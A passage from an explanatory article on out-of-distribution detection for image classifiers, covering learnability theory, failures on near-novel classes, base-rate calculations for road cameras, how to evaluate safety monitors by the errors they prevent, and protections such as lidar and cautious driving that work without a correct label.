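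Li and colleagues give an example in which each input is a single number instead of a picture. Known values follow a bell curve around 0 and novel ones a bell curve around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Scoring each value by its distance from 0, which suits the known data best, gives an AUROC of about 85%. Scoring it by the value itself gives 92%. But if the novel values lie around −2 instead, the second method's AUROC falls to 8%. The better score depends on where the novel values lie, which can't be determined from the known values alone.

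In 2022, Zhen Fang and colleagues asked when detection is learnable, meaning that an algorithm trained on enough known data will get as close as desired to the lowest possible error. Their error combines mistakes on known and novel data, weighted by the share $\pi$ of inputs that are novel:

$$R = (1-\pi)\,R_{\text{known}} + \pi\,R_{\text{novel}}$$

The algorithm isn't given $\pi$ and must do well for every value of it, but no single rule is best for all values. Suppose all dogs, and 10% of the known pictures, fall in the same region of the feature space. If 1% of inputs are dogs, flagging everything in that region as novel gives an error of 9.9%, and accepting it gives 1%. If half are dogs, flagging gives 5% and accepting gives 50%.

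Fang and colleagues proved that when known and novel data overlap like this, detection isn't learnable, even if the available detectors include one that makes no mistakes on known data and another that makes none on novel data. Detection can also be unlearnable without overlap, because the novel data may take too many forms. They also proved that detection can be learnable under some restrictions, for example when there are finitely many possible inputs and no input can be both known and novel. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024) and *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) continue this work.

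Dogs can still be detected under the theorem, because photographs of dogs and cats hardly overlap. Their features in the three-class network do overlap, though, and a post-hoc detector uses only those features. A network that learned to tell dogs from cats would remove the overlap.

### Is the whole approach misspecified?

Li and colleagues conclude that detecting new classes with a classifier trained only on known ones is "fundamentally flawed", with no easy fix. A distance score measures how unusual an input's features are and a confidence score measures how uncertain its label is, but neither measures whether the input belongs to a new class.

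They think more data on the known classes doesn't help. They trained a final layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimated how uncertain its weights were. As the training set grew, that uncertainty shrank and detection got worse.

Adding an "unknown" class helps only when its examples resemble the novel inputs the network will later receive. In one experiment, a network was trained on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the unknowns. It recognised bottles and cans as unknown but often failed to do so for hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

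Other researchers accept much of the diagnosis but think a network can learn more from known pictures than it needs to assign class labels. BootOOD creates artificial novelty by mixing the features of two pictures from different classes, and trains an extra part of the network to expect shorter vectors for the mixtures. The mixtures should be shorter because the features of different classes point in different directions. For example, if two class averages of length 1 lie 120 degrees apart, their midpoint has length 0.5. Wang and colleagues report that BootOOD does better on near-OOD pictures than other methods that use no outliers. But they assume that the features of near-OOD pictures lie between known classes, whereas those of Li and colleagues' dogs overlapped with a single known class.

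Peng, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-dimensional Semantic Surprise Framework Based on Low-Entropy Semantic Manifolds*, train the network to place related classes near each other, so that "truck" is closer to "car" than to "cat". They report that their method performs best on a test that separates known, near-OOD and far-OOD pictures, but their own measurements cast some doubt on whether this arrangement explains the results. In the earlier method they compare with, the average angle was 68.6 degrees between related classes and 71.1 between unrelated ones. In theirs, the angles are 48.9 and 49.9. The classes moved closer together, but the gap between the two averages shrank from 2.5 degrees to 1.

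Dai and colleagues use the combination of objects in a picture. Their method, OCO, works as follows:

1. Divide the picture's features into six groups, called slots, that tend to cover different objects or parts. The network must be able to reconstruct the original features from the slots.
2. Predict a known class for each slot, and record which combinations occur in the training pictures.
3. Sort each new picture by whether its slots all agree, form a combination seen in training, or form a new one. Each group has its own novelty score.

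On a vision transformer, OCO gets an AUROC of 73.2 on SSB-hard, 1.2 points above the best of nine other detectors, and 81.8 on NINCO, 1.9 points above the best of them. With DINOv2, it leads on neither set. Another detector, which collects likely novel features while in use, gets 76.2 on SSB-hard, compared with 72.1 for OCO.

On ImageNet-200, requiring the reconstruction raised average AUROC from 90.8 to 92.8, and adding the co-occurrence scores raised it to 93.7. Without the reconstruction, those scores made detection worse. More than two thirds of the improvement came from making the network keep information that the labels alone don't require. This supports Li and colleagues' diagnosis, even though Dai and colleagues present their method as a solution.

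The oracle could help decide between the two views. Researchers would train two networks from scratch on the same known pictures, one ordinarily and one with a new method, and test both on many new classes graded by similarity, with all settings fixed in advance. If the oracle scores higher with the new method, the method has added information that ordinary training left out. If the oracle's score stays the same but the detector's score gets closer to it on every novel set, then known pictures were enough to find the useful directions, which Li and colleagues doubt. Gains on some sets and losses on others would support their doubt.

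An oracle could also show whether a detector missed nearly all the fur seals in NINCO because fine-tuning had erased the difference between fur seals and sea lions, or because the detector failed to use that difference.

Existing results support part of each view. PLUS improved near-OOD detection using known pictures alone, so those pictures reveal some of the useful directions, though the best scores rose only a little. On plankton, networks trained from scratch did much better, perhaps because separating so many kinds of plankton takes detailed features. Li and colleagues are right that nothing in ordinary training guarantees useful features, but calling the whole approach flawed is too strong, because a demanding set of known classes can apparently produce them anyway.

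### Distant images that also slip through

Shared features can't explain every miss. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author as the work on related classes, studies very simple and noisy pictures. The table shows the share of novel pictures each detector accepted when CIFAR-100 was the known set and the threshold was set to accept 95% of known pictures.

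| Detector | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Textures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MSP | 2.8% | 84.8% | 86.1% |
| Energy | 0.01% | 87.2% | 85.3% |
| Mahalanobis | 100% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| ViM | 97.0% | 69.8% | 79.1% |
| Nearest neighbour | 31.3% | 42.1% | 41.0% |
| D-KNN | 2.3% | 32.0% | 35.6% |

Handwritten digits look nothing like the objects in CIFAR-100, yet the Mahalanobis score accepts all of them. Energy, on the same network, accepts almost none. The network evidently responded differently to the digits, but the distance scores did not capture the difference. In contrast, the features of the dogs among cats contained little that any score could use to detect them. Black frames gave a similar contrast between the Mahalanobis score and MSP on a ConvNeXt.

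Peng and colleagues blame neural collapse, which concentrates nearly all the variation in a few principal directions, so those directions dominate an ordinary distance. Suppose known pictures typically differ by 1 in the principal directions and by 0.05 in the rest. A digit that also differs by 1 in the principal directions but by 0.2 in the rest is four times as far out in those remaining directions as a typical known picture. But its squared distance is 1.04 instead of 1.0025, a difference that ordinary variation easily hides.

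Their detector, D-KNN, measures the nearest-neighbour distance separately in the two sets of directions, puts the two distances on the same scale and combines them. It detected the digits and also raised AUROC on pictures with Gaussian noise from 79.7 to 94.9.

This explanation suits the nearest-neighbour score but not the Mahalanobis score, which already divides by the variance in each direction and so gives small deviations more weight. For the Mahalanobis score, Müller and Hein's explanation for black frames, that simple pictures produce short feature vectors, seems more likely, but nobody tested it on these digits. Peng and colleagues offer a proof that D-KNN's errors vanish under complete collapse. The proof assumes that known and novel pictures differ by some minimum amount, which may not hold for a close relative of a known class.

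The fix also does not help in every case. On ImageNet-1K with a ResNet-50, D-KNN lowers the share of accepted NINCO pictures only slightly, from 42.5% to 40.5%, and raises the share of accepted ImageNet-O pictures from 64.9% to 74.5%.

### When a known object looks unfamiliar

If detectors respond to missing familiar features, then blur or an artistic style should cause false alarms, because it weakens the features of a known object. A blurred car may have fewer car features than a clear tractor has truck features, so a detector could flag the car and accept the tractor. MSP's below-chance result in separating shifted known pictures from near-OOD ones fits this explanation.

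Generative models accept blurred pictures because smooth pixels are easy to predict, not because the pictures share class features with the training data. Resemblance also doesn't explain some other failures, such as the road objects that never got a bounding box and the surgical classifier's possible use of "Grasper" as a catch-all label.

Training that improves detection of new classes can also make a network less accurate on known ones. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, using the same 597 ImageNet classes as OpenOOD. It detected most kinds of new class better than an ordinary network did, but its accuracy was more than 10% lower on known classes with a changed appearance.

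## What this means for a perception system in use

How much a weakness on near-OOD objects matters depends on how often a system encounters them. Benchmarks can't show how often this happens, because researchers choose the mix of novel images in each one.

### Which unknowns a camera meets

A camera fixed to a car records only what is on or near roads. It will almost never photograph a kitchen or a handwritten digit, but it will eventually pass a tractor, a road sweeper or a mobility scooter. A microscope or a camera above a production line is also limited to one kind of scene. The unfamiliar things these systems record should therefore tend to resemble their training data.

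However, objects from the same setting share its lighting and background but don't necessarily resemble a known class. A mattress on a motorway, for example, doesn't look like a vehicle. Bubbles constantly pass plankton cameras, yet Han and colleagues counted them as far-OOD. A fixed setting rules out most of the unrelated photo collections used in benchmarks, but the remaining unknowns include both objects that resemble known classes, such as tractors, and objects that don't, such as mattresses.

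There is very little evidence on what inputs deployed systems receive. *SeNeDiF-OOD* (Antequera-Sánchez, Suárez-Díaz and colleagues, 2026) describes MonuMAI, an app that classifies monuments in users' photographs into four architectural styles. Over more than four years, users sent pictures without monuments, blurred and rotated shots, ordinary buildings, monuments in other styles, and patterns meant to cause errors. These included both near and far unknowns, but this is a weak counterexample because users choose what to photograph. The paper doesn't report how common each kind was. Its test set has 1,550 completely unrelated pictures and 781 monuments in unknown styles, but the researchers selected these and took some from Wikimedia.

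*WOD-E2E* (2025) describes a search of Waymo's driving records for rare and difficult situations. An automatic filter kept 0.1% of the miles driven, and manual review reduced that to 0.03%. These figures cover rare situations rather than new classes of object. One category, for example, is cut-ins, where an ordinary vehicle moves into the lane ahead. CODA counted unusual objects, but its search probably discarded many near-OOD ones.

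The claim that unknown objects tend to resemble the training data is therefore plausible but untested. A team could test it by reviewing a random sample of its own recordings, but if a new object appears once every ten hours, finding a hundred would take about a thousand hours of footage.

### A base-rate example

Suppose a road classifier handles one picture per second, or 3,600 per hour, and each picture shows one object. A new object appears once every ten hours and, for now, in only one picture. That makes 100 new objects in 1,000 hours.

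The example uses the error rates that Shin and Kim report for ASH on a ResNet-50, which are an FPR95 of 63.33% for near-OOD pictures and 19.52% for far-OOD ones. It assumes OpenOOD v1.5's convention, so each threshold catches 95% of the novel pictures. The rates come from ImageNet, so they only stand in for those of a real road system.

If $N$ is the number of pictures per hour, $r$ the number of novel ones, $t$ the share of novel pictures caught and $f$ the share of known pictures flagged, the share of alarms that are real is

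$$\frac{r\,t}{r\,t + (N-r)\,f}$$

With the near-OOD threshold, this is $0.095 / 2{,}280$, or about 1 in 24,000.

A detector uses one threshold at a time, so the table also shows what happens when a team sets that threshold for far-OOD objects but the system encounters near-OOD ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the near-OOD AUROC of 78.17 implies that the threshold catches about 60% of the near-OOD objects.

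| | Near objects, near threshold | Far objects, far threshold | Near objects, far threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarms per hour | 2,280 | 703 | 703 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 1 in 24,000 | 1 in 7,400 | about 1 in 12,000 |
| New objects missed per 1,000 hours | 5 | 5 | about 40 |

Even the far threshold raises an alarm every five seconds, so no team would keep it. If a team allowed one false alarm per hour instead, the detector would catch about 15 of 100 far objects and 1 of 100 near ones, assuming the same bell curves. Both figures are rough because they depend on the extreme tails of the curves.

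Stronger networks miss considerably fewer new objects. With EVA02-L and the best of Müller and Hein's detectors, a threshold that flags 5% of known pictures misses about 28 of 100 near objects and 10 of 100 far ones. But at 3,600 pictures per hour, that threshold would still raise 180 false alarms per hour, and only about 1 alarm in 2,500 would be real if the new objects are near.

### Ten pictures of the same tractor

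In practice an object stays in view for a while. Suppose each is visible for ten seconds, and the camera records 360 objects per hour in ten pictures each. The system raises one alarm for an object if any picture of it crosses the far threshold. New objects still appear once every ten hours, and all of them are near-OOD.

If the ten scores were independent, the detector would miss a new object only if it missed all ten pictures, which has a probability of $0.4^{10}$, or about 1 in 10,000. But each known object would also be scored ten times, and the probability that at least one of those scores causes a false alarm is $1 - 0.805^{10}$, or 89%, which gives about 320 false alarms per hour.

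If all ten pictures get the same score, the extra pictures don't help, and the detector still misses 40 of 100 new objects. It raises about 70 false alarms per hour, and about 1 alarm in 1,200 is real. Actual footage is probably closer to this second case, since a tractor that looks like a truck in one picture usually still looks like one a second later.

Correlated pictures also make test results look more certain than they are. If a test has $n$ pictures, with $m$ of each object, and the results for two pictures of the same object have correlation $\rho$, the test is worth about

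$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent pictures. Take 1,000 pictures of ten tractors, 100 of each, with a correlation of 0.9. They are worth about 11 independent pictures. If the detector catches 60% of them, the margin of error is about 29 percentage points either way. Treating the pictures as independent would give 3 points.

The same problem can leak training data into a test. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) studied a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. They put all the pictures of a given runway in either the training set or the validation set, because pictures of one runway are too similar to divide between the two.

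### When a close miss is harmless

Failing to flag a new object may not matter much when the object closely resembles a known one. A car that treats a tractor as a truck will still avoid hitting it, and will follow at a sensible distance if it measures the tractor's speed. If so, near-OOD scores exaggerate the danger, because detectors most often miss objects that have been given a nearly correct label.

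That holds only if the two classes share the property that the system uses the label to infer. *Semantic-Drive* (2025), which describes a system for finding rare scenes in driving data, notes that detectors often label wheelchairs as pedestrians or cyclists. The pedestrian label is often harmless, but the cyclist label may not be if the system uses it to predict speed.

Suppose a wheelchair user starts to cross a lane 3.5 metres wide at 1.5 metres per second, and a car 20 metres away approaches at 50 km/h. The wheelchair user needs 2.3 seconds to cross, but the car arrives in 1.4 seconds. If its perception system treats the wheelchair user as a cyclist moving at 5 metres per second, it predicts that the lane will be clear after 0.7 seconds, and the car doesn't brake.

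The harm depends on what the label controls, such as predicted motion, stopping distance or how soon a radiologist looks at an X-ray. It also depends on which classes the system confuses. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example that reading a speed limit sign of 30 as 20 is much less serious than reading a stop sign as a speed limit of 30.

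### Judging a monitor by the errors it prevents

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that novelty is the wrong target for a safety monitor, the component that decides whether to reject a network's output. They would judge it on failure detection instead, whatever the cause of the error. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the network's scope is

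$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\}$$

and a perfect monitor rejects everything outside it. One advantage is that nobody has to decide how much blur makes a picture out-of-distribution. In one of their examples, a brightness change lowers a classifier's accuracy from 94% to 80%, so most of the changed pictures still get the right label.

Researchers simulated a perfect out-of-distribution detector by telling it which inputs were known and which were novel, then counted how many classifier errors it would stop. In most of the 18 tests with new classes, more than 7% of the errors got through, because the classifier also makes mistakes on known classes. The results were worse for changed appearance and for adversarial attacks, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. In a comparison of six real monitors across 54 tests, one looked clearly the most cautious when judged by errors, but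 not when judged by novelty.

The 7% depends on how many novel pictures a test contains, and it could be far higher in use. If the road classifier in the base-rate example is 95% accurate on known objects, then every ten hours it makes about 1,800 mistakes on known objects and one on a new object. A perfect novelty detector would prevent about 1 in 1,800 of these errors.

This is a strong reason to count all errors, but it also shows why a simple count is inadequate. Most of those 180 mistakes might be cars briefly labelled as trucks, while the one new object might be a person in a wheelchair. Guerin and colleagues' paper on evaluating monitors deals with this by scoring the consequences for the whole system. It uses three measures:

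- Safety gain is how much harm the monitor prevents.
- Residual hazard is how much harm remains.
- Availability cost is how much useful operation the system loses because of the monitor.

If every error is equally harmful, these are the shares of all pictures that produce rejected errors, accepted errors and rejected correct answers. Otherwise the evaluator has to assign a value to each outcome.

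The choice made a large difference in a driving simulation in which a pedestrian steps out between parked cars. The monitor stops the car if the picture has too little contrast or if boxes appear implausibly from one frame to the next. It did well when judged frame by frame, with a safety gain of 0.187, a residual hazard of 0.060 and an availability cost of 0.065. But it prevented only half of the accidents and reduced the car's running time by 80%. The simulation exaggerates that reduction, because once the car stops, it stays stopped until the run ends. Still, the result shows that a small share of false alarms can make a vehicle almost useless if each alarm triggers an emergency stop.

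False alarms can also be dangerous. In an example from the same paper, a drone has to choose an emergency landing site. If the monitor wrongly rejects a safe site, the drone may have to pick a worse one or drop by parachute where it is.

### Rejecting right and wrong answers alike

Dario and colleagues used the same three measures on their runway detector and counted every error equally. One of their monitors checks the aircraft's position and angle against the conditions the network was designed for. Another checks brightness, saturation and two other simple image statistics. A third checks whether the network's internal features look like those of its correct training detections.

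The network got 20.2% of the 2,212 test pictures wrong. Together, the three monitors rejected 48% of these errors, but also 39% of the pictures the network got right. Random rejection would have removed both groups at the same rate, so the monitors caught most of the errors simply by rejecting many pictures.

The table makes the same comparison for both image-based monitors, on ordinary pictures and on pictures corrupted at the lowest of three severity levels. The percentages are calculated from the published safety gains and availability costs.

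| Pictures | Network wrong | Image statistics: errors rejected | Image statistics: correct rejected | Features: errors rejected | Features: correct rejected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 20% | 19% | 20% | 8% |
| Brightness | 28% | 85% | 80% | 23% | 12% |
| Defocus blur | 25% | 30% | 35% | 22% | 11% |
| Fog | 24% | 37% | 41% | 21% | 10% |
| Frosted blur | 27% | 19% | 20% | 18% | 13% |
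| Gaussian noise | 32% | 100% | 100% | 12% | 17% |

The image-statistics monitor is hardly better than random at picking out errors. It does detect noisy and brightened pictures, as intended, and Dario and colleagues defend rejecting them as a precaution because such conditions are rare. The feature monitor is more selective on most rows, but it catches fewer than a quarter of the errors, and on noisy pictures it rejects correct answers more often than wrong ones.

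Slight corruption needs this kind of side-by-side test, and the results support the worry that monitors miss mild damage that already causes errors. The test covers one small network and simple monitors, so it can't show how well MSP or energy would perform. Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors currently reduce availability too much for safety-critical use.

### Testing a detector before relying on it

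A team can't test a detector on objects that nobody has thought of, but it can hide objects that it already knows:

1. Hold out some classes from the system's own label set, such as buses, and train the network without them. Repeat this with other classes, since one may be unusually easy. A large pretrained model has probably seen buses already, which makes the result optimistic.
2. Grade each held-out class by its similarity to the remaining ones, using visible attributes or a class tree. Do this before running the detector, so that its scores can't influence the grades.
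3. Keep all pictures of one object or place on the same side of every data split, and count results per object.
4. Add blur, noise and weather at low severity to both the known and held-out pictures. For each kind and severity, report the network's errors next to the shares of right and wrong answers that the detector rejects.
5. Fix the threshold on one group of held-out classes and test it on another.
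6. Report the result for the worst class, the alarms per hour and the number of objects missed.

The threshold needs separate care because AUROC doesn't depend on it. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (Dang, Delmas and colleagues, 2024) tested 24 combinations of dataset, network and score against nine threats each, including new classes, altered brightness and adversarial attacks. Thresholds worked best when tuned on examples of the same threat, which a team doesn't have if the threat is unknown. Adding examples of the other eight threats didn't make up for not having them.

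Without knowledge of the threat, the best approach was to use only known pictures, including those the network gets wrong, and choose the threshold that maximises

$$g = \sqrt{(\text{share of errors rejected}) \times (\text{share of correct answers accepted})}$$

This also gave a better balance than the usual rule of accepting 95% of correct answers.

Held-out classes from the system's own setting may be more useful than such a mixed collection of threats. In *Opportunistic Collaborative Planning with Large Vision Model Guided Control* (2025), a threshold chosen with five unknown classes also worked well on six others. This is only one driving experiment, but it is consistent with Dang and colleagues' suggestion that examples close to the expected threat might generalise better.

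A detector can also reject more known inputs than its threshold was set to reject. MonuMAI's new filter for unknown styles was meant to accept 95% of monuments in known styles, but it accepted only 81% in the final test.

An average detection rate can hide a class that the detector misses entirely. If it catches every object in 19 held-out classes and none in the twentieth, the average is still 95%. Bitterwolf and colleagues' fur seals were nearly such a case. A detector can also catch every object in a small class by luck. When it catches all $n$ independent objects in a class, the true miss rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. Showing that it misses fewer than 5% of tractors therefore requires a test on about 60 different tractors in which it catches them all.

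The last test should run the detector with the rest of the system. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes simulations that replay the same scenarios with and without a monitor. Comparing the runs shows the accidents the monitor prevents and the unnecessary interventions it causes.

### Protection that doesn't need the right class

To handle the remaining misses, a system needs safeguards that don't depend on an object's label, such as detecting obstacles without classifying them. *UNCOVER* (2024) adds an occupancy score to an object detector for driving. The score responds to objects from known and unknown classes but not to road or sky. The paper suggests adding depth information, since an object's shape can stand out even when its appearance doesn't.

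An occupancy score would help with the mattress, and with objects that never get a box. But a network also learns to produce this score from examples, so it may still miss an unusual enough object. The score also doesn't predict where an object will go, which was part of the problem in Tempe.

A second sensor, such as lidar or radar, measures position directly and doesn't depend on the features that make a tractor look like a truck. How much it adds depends on whether the two sensors miss the same objects. Suppose the camera misses 40 of 100 new objects and the lidar misses 10. Both sensors miss only 4 if their misses are independent, but 10 if the lidar's misses are all among the camera's. Heavy fog or a low, dark object could affect both sensors. The benefit disappears if the software discards every lidar detection that the camera doesn't confirm. *Semantic-Drive* points out that driving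 systems often filter out stationary objects as background to reduce false alarms, which can remove a real obstacle such as a dumpster blocking the road.

A system can also get a better label from another model. In the driving experiment with five and six unknown classes, an "unknown object" warning made the car query a larger model in the cloud, which identified the objects correctly. But the larger model had trained on all the classes, including those unknown to the car, so it would be less reliable for an object new to both. A query also takes time and needs a connection.

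A car can drive cautiously without a label for what it has detected. When a track could be a cyclist or a wheelchair user, the planner can keep the track's history through every change of label, leave room for both possible paths, and slow down a little before the label is settled. At a braking deceleration of 7 metres per second squared, a car needs about 14 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 9 metres from 40 km/h, excluding reaction time. Slowing slightly is a better response to an unreliable alarm than an emergency stop, because a false alarm then does little harm.

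A car that slowed down for each of the 70 false alarms per hour in the correlated example would brake about once every 50 seconds, which the drivers behind it might not expect. Caution also depends on the system detecting its own uncertainty. If the classifier is 99% confident that the tractor is a truck and the novelty score is also low, the planner gets no signal to slow down, so it needs to keep safe following distances and speeds even when there is no alarm.
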